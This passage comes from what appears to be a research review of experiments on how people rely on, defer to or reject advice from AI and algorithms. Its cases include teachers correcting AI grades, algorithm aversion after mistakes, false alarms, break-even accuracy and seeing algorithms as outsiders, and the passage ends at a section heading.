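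The researchers measured the remaining unfairness as the "grading fairness gap", the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair mark. A teacher who left the 5 in place had a gap of 3, and one who followed the checklist had a gap of 0.

| Version | Average gap, colleague's label | Average gap, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
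| Lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the mark was too harsh, the remaining unfairness was 22% larger under the AI label, after adjusting for factors such as the teachers' age, education, subject and usual leniency. The raw averages differ by about 14%. The label lowered the student's grade by about a third of a mark out of ten.

When the mark was too generous, the label made no reliable difference. The confidence interval includes an effect as large as the one in the harsh version, so this result alone doesn't show that the label was irrelevant. However, a combined analysis found that the label's effect differed between the two versions.

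The table also shows that teachers left much of the error in place under either label. Even with a checklist, they closed only about half of the three-point gap in the harsh version and less in the lenient one. The 5 probably acted as an anchor, since the teachers saw it before forming their own opinion. But both groups had the same anchor and checklist, so the extra 0.30 must be due to the stated source. That difference is an unusually direct measure of deference, though it comes from a single exercise that affected no real student.

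#### Why the label mattered

After entering their mark, the teachers rated the original grader's ability, intent, fairness and responsibility, and said whether they understood the reasons for the mark. The researchers used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect is explained by a measured perception. In the harsh version, perceived ability accounted for 73% of the label's effect and perceived responsibility for 47%. The two shares overlap because teachers who rated a grader highly on one quality tended to do so on others. The researchers conclude that teachers let the AI's harsh mark stand because they saw a strict machine as competent and accountable.

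Other results from Goulas and colleagues make this explanation hard to accept as it stands. The mediation effect is the product of two links, one from the label to perceived ability and one from perceived ability to the gap. This product was positive in the harsh version, so both links must have the same sign. But they also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions. If so, teachers who thought less of the grader must have left more of its error in place, which is the opposite of what the explanation requires. Teachers also rated the grader after correcting its marks, so a heavy correction might have lowered the rating.

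Teachers rated the colleague differently depending on whether the colleague had been harsh or lenient, while their ratings of the AI hardly changed. Goulas and colleagues take this to mean that teachers see an algorithm as a fixed follower of rules. It might also mean that teachers blame a colleague for being unfair to a student in a way they do not blame a machine, and so correct the colleague more forcefully. A third group shown the 5 with no stated source would help distinguish excessive deference to the AI from extra severity toward the colleague.

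The label effect in the harsh version was clear among teachers under 51, those with a postgraduate degree, those in the humanities and those who considered themselves good with technology, but not among the others. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Megalokonomou describing these teachers as the people one would expect to be the most critical users of AI. The evidence that they oversee AI less well than their colleagues is weak, because the confidence intervals of some of the groups overlap.

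### Experts, peers and chatbots

Logg and colleagues cite an older experiment in which people imagined being patients and followed a recommendation to have an operation more often when it came from a doctor than from a computer. This could mean that people distrust computers or that they respect doctors. To tell which, an experiment needs human advisers of different status.

Fu and Hanaki asked students to read news articles that mixed human writing with text from GPT-2, an early language model, and to estimate what proportion a person had written. The students then saw an estimate from ChatGPT, running the more advanced GPT-4, or from a fellow student. In a follow-up experiment, other students received estimates from linguists, students in earlier sessions or ChatGPT.

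The students relied more on ChatGPT and on the linguists than on their peers. It made no difference whether the peers were taking part on the same day or had done so earlier. The ranking of ChatGPT and the linguists was less stable. Students relied on the linguists less than the first group relied on ChatGPT, but more than the follow-up group relied on ChatGPT. Fu and Hanaki suspect that beliefs about AI's ability to detect AI-written text changed between the experiments. If they are right, findings about whether people prefer a machine or an expert may not hold for long.

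The design is closer to real use than a pure label experiment because each adviser gave its own real estimates. The drawback is that the advice differed in quality as well as source. Students improved mainly when they relied on good advice, so choosing a prestigious adviser did not help by itself.

### Names, faces and a friendly tone

In a 2026 experiment with panels of AI advisers, human-like features made no detectable difference to how much people relied on the advice. Earlier work gave some reason to expect such features to increase reliance. Fu and Hanaki cite work by Castelo and colleagues (2019) in which making algorithms seem more human reduced aversion to them on subjective tasks.

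Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave each participant in Japan one of three tasks: predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. Participants received advice from three AI systems, each right 70% of the time. For 88 participants, the advisers had names, photographs of faces and a conversational style. The researchers compared this group with 89 people from an earlier part of the study who had seen plain AI advisers. A separate check confirmed that people found the advisers with names and faces more human-like than the plain ones.

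| Task | Switched to the panel's answer, plain AI | Switched to the panel's answer, human-like AI |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 64% | 63% |
| Reoffending | 40% | 41% |
| Dating | 45% | 52% |

Neither these differences nor the differences in accuracy were statistically significant. However, each group had only about 30 people and individuals varied a great deal, so the margin of error on each comparison is roughly 13 percentage points either way. The experiment therefore makes a large effect unlikely but cannot exclude a moderate one. The plain group had also taken part earlier, so the comparison was not fully randomised.

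The human-like presentation changed some opinions but barely changed behaviour. On the income task, participants felt more strongly that they had made the decision themselves, and on the dating task they thought the AI could save them more effort. A designer who relied on a satisfaction survey might wrongly conclude that the faces had made the system more persuasive.

Agreement among the advisers had a much larger association with reliance. On the income task with plain advisers, participants switched to the panel's answer 84% of the time when all three agreed and 44% when one dissented. But when participants were right and the panel was wrong, they kept their answer only 21% of the time if the panel was unanimous, compared with 60% if it was split. Tsuchiya and Baba did not assign agreement at random, so the cases themselves may explain part of this difference. Still, participants apparently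 paid more attention to the advisers' conclusions than to their appearance.

### Stating how accurate the adviser is

People infer an adviser's likely accuracy from a label such as "algorithm" or "linguist", even if the experimenter states none. Someone who prefers the algorithm may expect better answers from it without having any feelings about machines. One way to test this is to state the same accuracy for both advisers.

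In their main experiments, Vodrahalli and colleagues labelled the adviser as either human or AI and told every participant that it was right 80% of the time. The label still changed about six answers in a hundred, in line with what participants believed about people and AI. It should have made no difference if participants had fully believed the figure and cared only about accuracy. Telling operators that two advisers are equally accurate therefore does not entirely replace what they already believe about them.

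The team then varied the stated accuracy on the painting task, telling some people 65% and others 95%, while the advice stayed the same. A simple calculation shows how much this ought to matter. People identified the period correctly 66% of the time without help. If their errors were independent of the adviser's, then whenever the two disagreed, the probability that the adviser was right would be:

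A(1 − H) / [A(1 − H) + H(1 − A)]

As before, A is the adviser's accuracy and H the person's own.

| Stated accuracy of adviser | Probability that the adviser is right in a disagreement |
|---|---|
| 65% | 49% |
| 80% | 67% |
| 95% | 91% |

A person who believed the lowest stated accuracy would have had no reason to favour the advice over their own answer, while a person who believed the highest should nearly always have followed the advice.

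Vodrahalli and colleagues focus on whether the same factors predicted heeding the advice at each level of stated accuracy. Most did, but one exception was the adviser's confidence about a particular painting. More confident advice made people more likely to adjust their answers when the stated accuracy was 65% or 80%, but had no reliable effect when it was 95%. People who believe an adviser is almost always right may see little need to check how sure it is in a given case. That would be a mistake in this experiment, because the advice was right only about 77% of the time regardless of the stated accuracy. The finding about confidence comes from a single task and the estimates are imprecise, so it is better treated as a hypothesis for further tests.

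Prior beliefs had an inconsistent effect. When the adviser's stated accuracy was 80%, people were more likely to follow the kind of adviser, AI or human, that they thought was better at the task. This relationship disappeared at 65% and reversed at 95%. The pattern has no obvious explanation and may be noise.

A stated accuracy is an average, so a system that is right in 95% of all cases may do much worse on unusual ones, where professionals most need to know whether to defer. Operators can learn how the system performs on those cases only by watching it work.

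### What the pooled evidence adds

Qin and colleagues (2025) pooled more than 160 studies to test what they call the capability–personalization framework. Under this framework, people should prefer AI to a human when they think that the AI is more capable at the task and that the task doesn't require attention to what is particular about an individual. If either condition fails, they should prefer the human.

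The framework fits several of the results above. Most people probably think that a program can count heads in a photograph and that nobody's personal circumstances affect the answer. The sarcasm task fails the first condition, since participants expected people to do better. The romantic attraction experiment is harder to explain, because whether one stranger will like another seems very personal, yet participants gave the algorithm more weight. Perhaps they saw the task as predicting an average reaction. But if researchers can decide only after the fact whether a task seemed personal to participants, the framework explains less than it appears to.

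Zehnle and colleagues (2025) pooled 440 effect sizes on how people respond to AI and found a slight aversion on average (d = −0.21). The statistic d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual responses vary. If responses follow a bell curve, a d of −0.21 means that a randomly chosen response to AI would be more favourable than a randomly chosen response to a human about 44% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The weight-guessing experiment found an effect twice as large in the opposite direction, a preference for the algorithm with d = 0.42.

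These two numbers are compatible because the average covers many kinds of task and response, while the weight-guessing experiment measured one behaviour on one task with a known answer. An average of −0.21 could combine strong aversion in some settings with appreciation in others, so it is a poor guide to how an operator will treat any particular system.

### What people say and what they do

The Greek teachers said they did not want AI to grade. On a scale from −5 to +5, they averaged −1.0 for willingness to let it grade and −1.3 for whether that was ethically acceptable. About three in four of the teachers who explained their reservations raised moral concerns, such as whether a machine could allow for a student's illness or difficult home life. The capability–personalization framework predicts this reluctance for tasks that people see as personal. Yet the teachers corrected the AI's harsh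 mark less than they corrected a colleague's.

One reason for the gap is that the two measures capture different judgments. Objecting to machines grading students is a view about who should have authority, whereas deciding whether to change a 5 means judging whether that mark is wrong, and by how much. A teacher can consistently oppose automated grading in general and find a particular automated mark plausible. The teachers also kept the final say, so they could accept the mark without giving up the authority they wanted to keep.

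Effort may be another reason, since disapproving of AI on a questionnaire takes only a moment, while overruling its mark means choosing a different one and being prepared to defend it. This experiment can't show how much effort mattered, because the checklist made the right mark easy to find and correcting the colleague took the same effort.

Logg and colleagues point out that people can also consider an adviser better than themselves and still not act on its advice. In their airline experiment, participants were on average more confident in the algorithm's estimate than in their own, but a third of those who could choose their own estimate did so. Asking operators whether they trust a system therefore cannot replace measuring what they do with its advice.

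Hypothetical choices by consumers are even further from professional practice. A person who imagines being a patient and picks a human doctor over a program is choosing who will provide a service. A bad choice has no consequences, and the person has no medical opinion of their own to weigh against the advice. A radiologist usually doesn't choose whether the hospital buys the program. Its output appears beside the scan, and the radiologist must combine it with their own trained judgement and sign the result.

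Consumer studies can predict whether patients will accept an AI service and may suggest what professionals believe about a system before they first use it, but they cannot show how much weight professionals will give its advice. Lay people preferred the algorithm to human advice, while the national security forecasters mostly kept to their own judgement whatever the source. The dermatologists also treated the two labels alike, but they changed nearly a third of their answers, so groups of professionals can differ greatly in how readily they take advice.

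## Experiments in which the adviser makes mistakes

In the best-known experiments on how people respond to an adviser's mistakes, participants watched a statistical model make predictions and then became less willing to bet on it, even though it predicted better than they did. Later experiments also found that people trust or rely on an adviser less after it makes mistakes, but the results conflict on whether the drop is larger for a machine than for a person.

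### A paid choice after feedback

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) named the effect and reported five experiments with 2,367 participants. In the first, 361 people played the role of a business-school admissions officer. They read facts about real past applicants, such as test scores, interview quality and work experience, and predicted each one's percentile in the class. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts.

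The researchers divided participants at random into four groups, which differed in what they saw before the main task:

- The control group saw no predictions.
- The human group made 15 predictions and learned the true percentile after each.
- The model group made no predictions, but saw 15 of the model's next to the true percentiles.
- The model-and-human group made 15 predictions and saw their own answer, the model's answer and the true percentile each time.

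Before making ten more predictions, everyone had to choose whether the model's predictions or their own would count for all ten. They would earn a dollar for each counted prediction that was within five percentiles of the truth. The model was the better choice, since its predictions in the first stage had missed by 23 percentiles on average, compared with 27 for the participants' own.

In two further experiments, people estimated where a US state ranks by number of departing airline passengers, a task that Logg and colleagues later borrowed. The model's average error was about half the participants'. The second experiment repeated the first with more people, because some similar studies before the first had given weaker results. *Reproducing the original findings*, an independent re-analysis of the larger experiment's data, produced the same results as those published.

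| What participants had seen | Chose the model | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No predictions | 145 of 267 | 54% |
| Their own predictions | 157 of 261 | 60% |
| The model's predictions | 111 of 253 | 44% |
| Both | 106 of 255 | 42% |

Overall, 57% of participants who had not seen the model at work bet on it, compared with 43% of those who had. Seeing their own errors did not reliably change people's choices.

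In the admissions experiment, people who had seen both sets of predictions chose the model less often than people who had not seen the model's, by an estimated 37 to 41 percentage points. The gap was smaller in the first airline experiment (12 to 13 points) and in a version of the admissions task where the alternative was a stranger's predictions (22 to 24 points). These ranges were calculated from the published test statistics, assuming that between 30 and 70% of participants chose the model overall.

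Across the five experiments, 610 of the 741 people who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better. Among these people, there is still a clear effect in three of the four experiments that varied the feedback. In the fourth, the smaller airline experiment, the remaining gap could be due to chance.

### What the feedback taught participants

Dietvorst and colleagues attribute the effect to seeing the model err. But the feedback also showed participants that the model was much less accurate overall than they had imagined. If the percentiles are spread evenly, someone who answers 50 every time will miss by 25 on average. The model missed by an average of 23, which is modestly better, while the participants did worse, missing by 27.

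The experiment with a stranger's predictions shows how far participants' expectations were from the forecasters' actual accuracy. Participants estimated how often each forecaster came within five percentiles of the truth. Each prediction that accurate earned a dollar, so the actual rate can be calculated from the average earnings.

| Forecaster | Expected, with no feedback | Expected, after watching that forecaster only | Actual |
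|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 53% | 38% | 18% |
| Stranger | 45% | 37% | 14% |

Participants initially expected more of the model than of the other forecaster, as the perfect automation schema predicts, and they lowered their estimate of its accuracy by more. But after watching it, they still believed it was twice as accurate as it really was, so losing confidence had brought them closer to the truth. They ended up with almost the same estimate for both forecasters, when the real difference was four points.

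The expected rate fell by 15 points for the model and 8 for the stranger. The 7-point difference has a standard error of about 4, so it could be due to chance. Confidence ratings on a five-point scale show a similar pattern. Watching the model lowered confidence in it from 3.30 to 2.86, and watching the stranger lowered confidence in the stranger from 3.11 to 2.79. The contrast was larger when the model was compared with the participant instead of a stranger. In the first admissions experiment, confidence in the model fell from 3.04 to 2.49 among those who watched it. People who saw only their own mistakes rated their confidence in themselves at 2.47, which was not reliably lower than the control group's 2.70.

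After seeing the model's predictions, participants were about equally confident in the model and the person, yet most bet on the person. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people generally chose the model only if they were more confident in it than in the person, a tendency that matters as much as the fall in confidence.

The data do not support one possible explanation, that people will accept a larger average error for a better chance of getting an answer exactly right and think that only a person can offer that chance. In every condition where the researchers asked, participants thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction. Among those in the larger airline experiment who individually believed this, 63% chose the model if they had not seen it at work and 55% if they had.

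### Comparing two advisers

In four of the five experiments, the alternative to the model was the participant's own judgement, so they cannot separate harshness toward a machine from self-confidence. One of them suggests that self-confidence did affect the choice. All 206 participants saw both sets of predictions, and the payment rules varied between groups. People who could earn a dollar by coming within 20 percentiles chose the model less often than those who had to come within 5 or whose pay depended on their average error. The easier target raised their self-confidence to 3.20, compared with 2.67 in the other groups, and left their confidence in the model about the same. Participants were also more willing to choose the model over a stranger than over themselves, although that comparison is between separate experiments.

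Only the experiment with the stranger's predictions compared two advisers, and it did not equalise their mistakes. The person usually made larger mistakes than the algorithm, so the claim that people abandon an algorithm sooner than a person for the same mistake is an inference. It is a reasonable one, since people who forgave the larger mistakes would presumably have forgiven smaller ones. A more direct test would give each participant advice from either a person or an algorithm and compare what participants do after the advice fails.

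In *Understanding algorithm aversion* (Prahl and Van Swol, 2017), participants made 14 forecasts for a hospital's operating rooms with advice from either a person or a computer, and received bad advice midway through. Over the whole task, participants did not use the person's advice more than the computer's, but after the bad advice, those advised by the computer reduced their use of advice significantly more than those advised by the person. Overconfidence cannot easily explain this difference, because the alternative to the advice was the participant's own estimate in both groups. Participants also said they had much more in common with the human adviser, though the experiment gave them no relationship with either. They might therefore have seen the computer as an outsider, a possibility that other experiments have since examined.

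Prahl then studied what happens when a computer takes over from a person. Participants made 20 forecasts and got a new adviser after the tenth. Some went from a human to an automated adviser or the reverse, while others got another adviser of the same kind. People used an automated adviser more at first if it had replaced a human than if it had replaced another automated one. After bad advice, they used it less. They also rated the quality of its advice lower, and rated human advisers who had replaced a machine higher.

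Prahl attributes this to a contrast effect, in which someone who has just worked with a fallible person is especially aware that a machine is supposed to be better. Hospitals and banks usually introduce a decision-support system where people previously gave the advice, so the result suggests that new systems are judged more harshly than most advisers in laboratory experiments. However, the participants had known their first adviser for only ten forecasts, and people might miss a long-time colleague for other reasons.

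### Whether people forgive human experts more readily

A 2022 series of three experiments with 823 participants tested the perfect automation schema directly and did not support it. Participants decided on loans, estimated the number of malignant cells in simulated X-rays, or judged how reactive the containers in a simulated chemical plant were. Each received recommendations from a human expert, an AI or a conventional decision-support system. Half received only correct recommendations, while the others saw one obvious mistake, which left their adviser 90% reliable.

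| Task | Trust in human expert | Trust in AI | Trust in conventional system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 85 | 76 | 78 |
| X-rays | 83 | 66 | 70 |
| Chemical plant | 79 | 67 | 67 |

According to the schema, people should trust machines more than humans at first and lose more trust in them after a mistake. In these experiments, people trusted the human adviser more, whether or not they had seen a mistake. In the X-ray and chemical-plant tasks, mistakes lowered trust, but the effect was weaker and uncertain in the loan task. The loan and X-ray experiments found no difference in how readily people forgave the three advisers, and the chemical-plant experiment showed the same general pattern.

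The way these experiments described the human adviser probably explains much of the difference from earlier work. Earlier experiments often compared a machine with an anonymous participant, whereas these used an expert in the subject. Prahl cites research by Wærn and Ramberg in which people also trusted human experts more than expert systems. He also suggests that people may favour machines for detection and humans for forecasting. The X-ray and chemical-plant experiments count against this, because people trusted the human more in both of these detection tasks.

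These results don't rule out harsher treatment of machines. With about 46 people for each combination of adviser and outcome, a single experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in forgiveness only if it was about 0.7 standard deviations or larger. For the three experiments combined, the threshold is about 0.4, which is as large as the whole effect of the algorithm label in the weight-guessing task. The researchers also compared different people's ratings at the end. An experiment with repeated advice can follow the same people before and after a mistake, which usually makes it possible to detect smaller effects.

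Trust and behaviour also diverged on the loan task. Participants who had seen a mistake departed further from their adviser's recommendations, but the type of adviser made no difference to how far. They reported more trust in the human expert but did not follow the expert's figures more closely. Yet when the researchers asked who should decide on a loan for them, participants preferred either of the technical systems to the human.

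More recent evidence also casts doubt on a general aversion to algorithms. In a preregistered experiment, Antoniou (2025), *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, had people evaluate answers to economic questions and varied what they knew about the source. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers. This null result concerns how people judge an answer, so it doesn't contradict Prahl and Van Swol, who also found no overall preference for human advice and saw an asymmetry only after the adviser had failed.

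### Which mistakes cost the most

An adviser's mistake reduces reliance only if the operator notices it. In most of these experiments, the researchers revealed the right answer or made the mistake obvious. But a radiologist may wait months to learn whether a tool was right, or never find out. Until then, only mistakes the radiologist can recognise unaided will reduce reliance on the tool, and these are mostly mistakes on easy cases.

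*Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust in Automated Aids* (Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson, 2006) describes an experiment in which participants searched for targets with the help of an automated aid. For some, the aid made mistakes only on difficult trials, and for others it also failed on trials that people found easy. Those who saw it fail on easy trials trusted the aid less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, and performed worse overall. It made little difference whether the failure on an easy trial was a missed target or a false alarm.

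This reaction makes more sense toward a human adviser than toward a machine. A colleague who cannot do simple sums is unlikely to be good at calculus, but an easy mistake is weaker evidence about a program, because tasks that are easy for people can be hard for programs and vice versa. An image classifier can fail on a tilted photograph that anyone could recognise and still outperform specialists on subtle tumours. An operator who then ignores its advice on difficult cases loses its help where it was most valuable.

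Mistakes unlike human ones are also the most useful kind for an operator overseeing a machine, because the operator can correct the machine on cases he or she finds easy and take its advice on the others. If the machine fails on the same cases as the operator, the operator will rarely catch the mistakes, and the two together will be little better than either alone. A machine that fails on cases the operator finds easy is therefore the better partner, but it will look less competent because so many of its mistakes are visible. The experiments provide no evidence that people naturally allow for this.

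#### False alarms and misses

False alarms can do more harm than misses when an operator has to decide whether to act on a warning. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) had 32 students perform a simulated steering task while an automated aid monitored another system for faults. Aids prone to false alarms reduced overall performance more than aids prone to misses. False alarms made students less willing to respond to alarms and to assume that all was well when the aid was silent. Misses seemed to affect only how students responded to the aid's silence.

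The problem is worse when the thing to be detected is rare. Take 10,000 cases, of which 100 have a disease. Suppose a system flags 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495 cases. It classifies about 95% of cases correctly, but only 90 of its 585 alarms, or 15%, are correct. An operator who investigates every alarm will find five or six false ones for each real one. The ten cases that the system misses produce no alarm, and many will go unnoticed for a long time.

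That operator could sincerely report that the system is nearly always wrong while its manufacturer advertises 95% accuracy, and both would be correct. Ignoring the alarms would still be a mistake if a missed disease is serious enough, since a flagged case is 15 times as likely as an average case to have the disease. The operator needs to know how much an alarm raises the probability of disease, and can't learn this from the overall accuracy or from a run of false alarms.

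#### Early and late mistakes

A mistake in the first week should lower an operator's opinion of a system more than the same mistake after a year. Suppose a new user starts with as much confidence in the system as if he had already seen it get nine out of ten cases right. If it gets its first case wrong, his estimate of its accuracy falls from 90% to 9 out of 11, or 82%. If it first gets 50 cases right, his estimate rises to 59 out of 60, or 98%, and a mistake on the next case lowers it only to 97%.

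In this model, 50 correct answers and one mistake give the same final estimate whether the mistake comes first or last, provided the user keeps watching. A user who gives up on the system after an early mistake, when the estimate is 82%, never sees the 50 correct answers that would have followed. Prahl's automated advisers were in a similar position when they replaced a person and then gave bad advice, because participants had little other experience of them.

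Operators who have seen a long run of good advice have less reason to check each answer, so they may be less likely to notice a late mistake. An unnoticed mistake reduces their trust less and may do more harm. People do not always treat a late mistake as one bad case in a long record, and this can be reasonable. A system that begins to fail after a software update has probably changed, and an operator who averages its new errors with years of good performance will react too slowly.

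### Reliability over many cases

Operators who see enough cases can judge a system by its record instead of its description. Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, combined the results of 20 studies in which people used automated aids to detect or diagnose problems. They estimated that an aid less than about 70% reliable was worse than no aid. Reliability mattered more when people were busy, which suggests that they depended on the aid more when they had less time to check it.

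Designers sometimes treat 70% as a rule, but the break-even point must depend on how good people are without help. It follows from the formula used earlier for the accuracy of an operator with advice. Advice does good when it corrects a wrong answer and harm when it overturns a right one. With H for the operator's accuracy alone, t for the share of right opposing advice that the operator takes and w for the share of wrong opposing advice, the two effects balance when the adviser's accuracy is:

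break-even accuracy = H·w / [H·w + (1 − H)·t]

The average rates that Berger and colleagues found in their ten datasets were 34% for t and 20% for w. Putting those into the formula gives these results:

| Operator's accuracy alone | Adviser's break-even accuracy |
|---|---|
| 60% | 47% |
| 70% | 58% |
| 80% | 70% |
| 90% | 84% |

An operator who is right 80% of the time therefore breaks even with an adviser that is right about 70% of the time. The match with Wickens and Dixon's figure is a coincidence of the inputs and does not confirm it. The table shows why a fixed threshold would mislead. If both yielded at these average rates, a tool that is right 75% of the time would help a trainee who scores 60% and harm a specialist who scores 90%. The formula assumes that operator and adviser err independently, and leaves out any time the adviser saves.

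An aid below the threshold does harm only because people keep following it, since they would do no worse than without an aid if they ignored it completely. In the soldier-detection experiments described earlier, students who saw the detector's verdict first were drawn toward its errors just as much when it was 60% accurate as when it was 90% accurate. People may need many cases, with prompt feedback, before a system's record affects how they use it.

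In the 2022 experiments, people consistently estimated that their adviser was less reliable than it had been. On the loan task, they put its reliability at 86% when it had made no mistakes and 83% when its record was 90%. These low estimates may be reasonable rather than a sign of distrust, because ten correct answers out of ten do not prove that an adviser is always right. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard estimate for someone with no prior opinion, adds one success and one failure to the record. It gives 92% (11 out of 12) for a perfect record of ten and 83% (10 out of 12) for a record with one mistake, which is almost exactly what people estimated after seeing a mistake on the loan task.

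The same rule cannot explain the other two tasks. Average estimates were 77% for the X-rays and 75% for the chemical plant, including people whose adviser had been perfect. Participants on these tasks underestimated their advisers, including the human experts. They may have found the tasks difficult and assumed that any adviser would too. They may also have seen an error in a medical or safety setting as serious enough to count for more than one case in ten.

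The participants in the larger airline experiment made the opposite mistake. Before seeing any predictions, they expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly and themselves to place 17. After ten rounds of feedback on both, they lowered their estimates to 16 and 9, but the true averages were 6 and 2. Whether people are too trusting or too sceptical after seeing an adviser's record seems to depend on what they expected at the start.

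### Regaining reliance

The simplest way for an adviser to regain reliance is to be right repeatedly while the operator watches. In the Bayes' rule example that compared a machine with a human adviser, one mistake raised the probability that the machine was faulty from 5% to 61%, and the probability returned to 5% only after ten correct answers. The experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues could not show such a recovery because participants made a single choice for all the remaining predictions and got no further feedback.

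#### Explaining the mistake

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, found that people initially considered an automated aid trustworthy but came to distrust it after watching it make errors, even when it was reliable. Those who learned why the aid might err trusted and relied on it more, even when it did not deserve the additional trust.

The explanation probably changed how operators interpreted mistakes. An unexplained failure could mean the whole system is broken, whereas a detector that mistakes shadows for soldiers has a specific weakness. A good explanation would let operators distrust the detector in shade and trust it elsewhere, which is the specificity Lee and See ask for. An explanation that only reassures them raises reliance everywhere, including where the system is weak. Researchers can tell these two kinds of explanation apart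 by measuring reliance on right and wrong advice separately afterward.

#### Showing that the system learns

People may also be reluctant to return to a machine because they think it will repeat its mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to compare the model with the human forecaster on a five-point scale, where 3 meant no difference and 5 meant the human was much better. Participants rated the human better at learning from mistakes, with averages of 3.7 to 3.9 across four experiments, and gave nearly the same ratings for getting better with practice. They thought the model was better at weighing information consistently and avoiding obvious mistakes.

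Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) tested whether this belief causes the aversion. In seven preregistered studies, consumers avoided algorithms that had made mistakes partly because they assumed that algorithms, unlike people, could not learn from their mistakes. Highlighting an algorithm's ability to learn increased trust in it and the share of people who chose it. The perfect automation schema alone would not predict this, because an algorithm that can learn has still made a surprising mistake.

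The participants were consumers who chose between sources of advice, so the effect may differ in size for a doctor or judge who must use whatever system their institution bought. Telling people that a system learns is also a sound remedy only if the system does improve. The statistical model in the admissions experiments, for example, did not improve between the first prediction and the last. A record of the system's error rate before and after each update would be better evidence of improvement than a statement that it uses machine learning.

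#### A more human manner

Prahl cites de Visser and colleagues (2016), who found that giving an automated adviser a more human appearance could make trust in it recover from bad advice as well as trust in a person does. Tsuchiya and Baba found no detectable effect of names and faces on reliance, but they did not study recovery after a mistake. Both results could hold if human features help mainly after a mistake. However, a face does not improve the adviser's later advice, so any reliance it restores is justified only if the adviser was already good enough.

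#### Letting people adjust the answer

The best-known remedy is to give people some control over the algorithm's output. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey followed up their original work with three studies in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016). Participants again chose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm, but some could modify the algorithm's forecasts if they chose it. Those participants were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm, and their forecasts were more accurate as a result.

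People chose the algorithm about as readily when they could make only small changes as when they could make larger ones. If they had wanted control to correct serious errors, a wider range should have attracted more of them. The researchers conclude that people want some say in the forecast, but not necessarily much. Participants who could modify the algorithm were also more satisfied with the process, more likely to believe that the algorithm was better than they were, and more likely to choose it for later forecasts.

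A tight limit on adjustments also protects accuracy. If people can change each forecast by at most two percentiles, they can add at most two percentiles to its error. In the original admissions task, the model's average error was about 23 percentiles and the participants' was about 27, so even the worst adjustments within that limit would have kept the average error to about 25. A limit of ten percentiles would not guarantee an improvement on the participants' own forecasts, because the worst adjustments could raise the average error to about 33.

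This works for numerical forecasts where the algorithm is known to be better on average and small changes do little harm. But many of the decisions that operators sign are yes or no, such as whether to do a biopsy, and leave no room for small adjustments. In the rare case where the algorithm is badly wrong, a limit on adjustments would also defeat the purpose of human oversight, because the operator would see the error but be unable to correct it. The studies measured whether people would choose an imperfect algorithm over their own forecasts, but a hospital that keeps a doctor in charge also wants that doctor to reject the algorithm when it fails.

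## Experiments on AI as a member of an out-group

People may have been harsher on the computer's bad advice in Prahl and Van Swol's experiment because they saw the computer as an outsider. They might place every machine in an out-group because it is not human, or they might treat a particular AI as one of their own or as a rival, depending on who built it or whose side it seems to be on. Researchers have found some evidence for both possibilities, but few measured whether people followed the AI's advice.

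### Whether people see algorithms as outsiders

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies, with 3,724 participants, on how people react when a government's algorithm fails. In a preliminary survey, 300 respondents read descriptions of three algorithms and three people doing government work, such as calculating unemployment benefits. They rated how much each belonged to the same group as they did, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). The algorithms averaged 1.86 and the people 5.34.

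The gap is very large, partly because of what the question asked. An algorithm is not a person, and people can say so without disliking it or doubting its work. The officials probably scored well because participants knew only that they were human. A comparison with foreign officials or supporters of a rival party would have shown whether people see algorithms as more distant than human outsiders.

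### Expecting the next algorithm to fail

The main experiments tested for algorithmic transference. In one, participants read a news article about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy whose home care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. In the real case an algorithm had decided the cut, but some participants read that a person had. Participants then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to make wrong calculations, again on a seven-point scale. Other experiments used different benefits and different states.

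| Failure described | Participants | Expected failure of another algorithm | Expected failure of another person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 205 | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Social security benefits | 300, matched to the US population | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| Accusations of benefit fraud | 202 with technical training or jobs | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Unemployment benefits | 502 | 5.44 | 4.77 |
| Unemployment benefits, repeated | 403, shared with the row below | 5.28 | 4.39 |
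| The same, with a note that the algorithms or people differ widely | | 4.64 | 4.45 |

The difference in the first three rows is about half a point (d ≈ 0.35). If one reader of each story were picked at random, the reader of the algorithm's story would be more pessimistic than the reader of the person's about 60% of the time. People who worked or had trained in technology showed the same effect as everyone else. In the experiment with 502 people, scores on a 16-question test of knowledge about AI and algorithms made no difference to the effect. In a further experiment, the effect was reliable only among people who scored above 3.17 on a five-point scale of discomfort with new technology.

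Participants in these comparisons read about a failed algorithm or a failed person, but there was no control group that read about neither. If people already expect algorithms to calculate benefits badly, they would give the same ratings without transferring anything from the story. Participants in several experiments were told that 35 to 40% of such calculations are inaccurate, to give everyone the same starting point, but the figure did not distinguish between algorithms and people. The human version of the story may also have seemed odd, because in the social security article a single person appeared to be calculating benefits for claimants across Britain. Readers may have seen little reason to expect another government to repeat that arrangement.

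### Why the failure spreads

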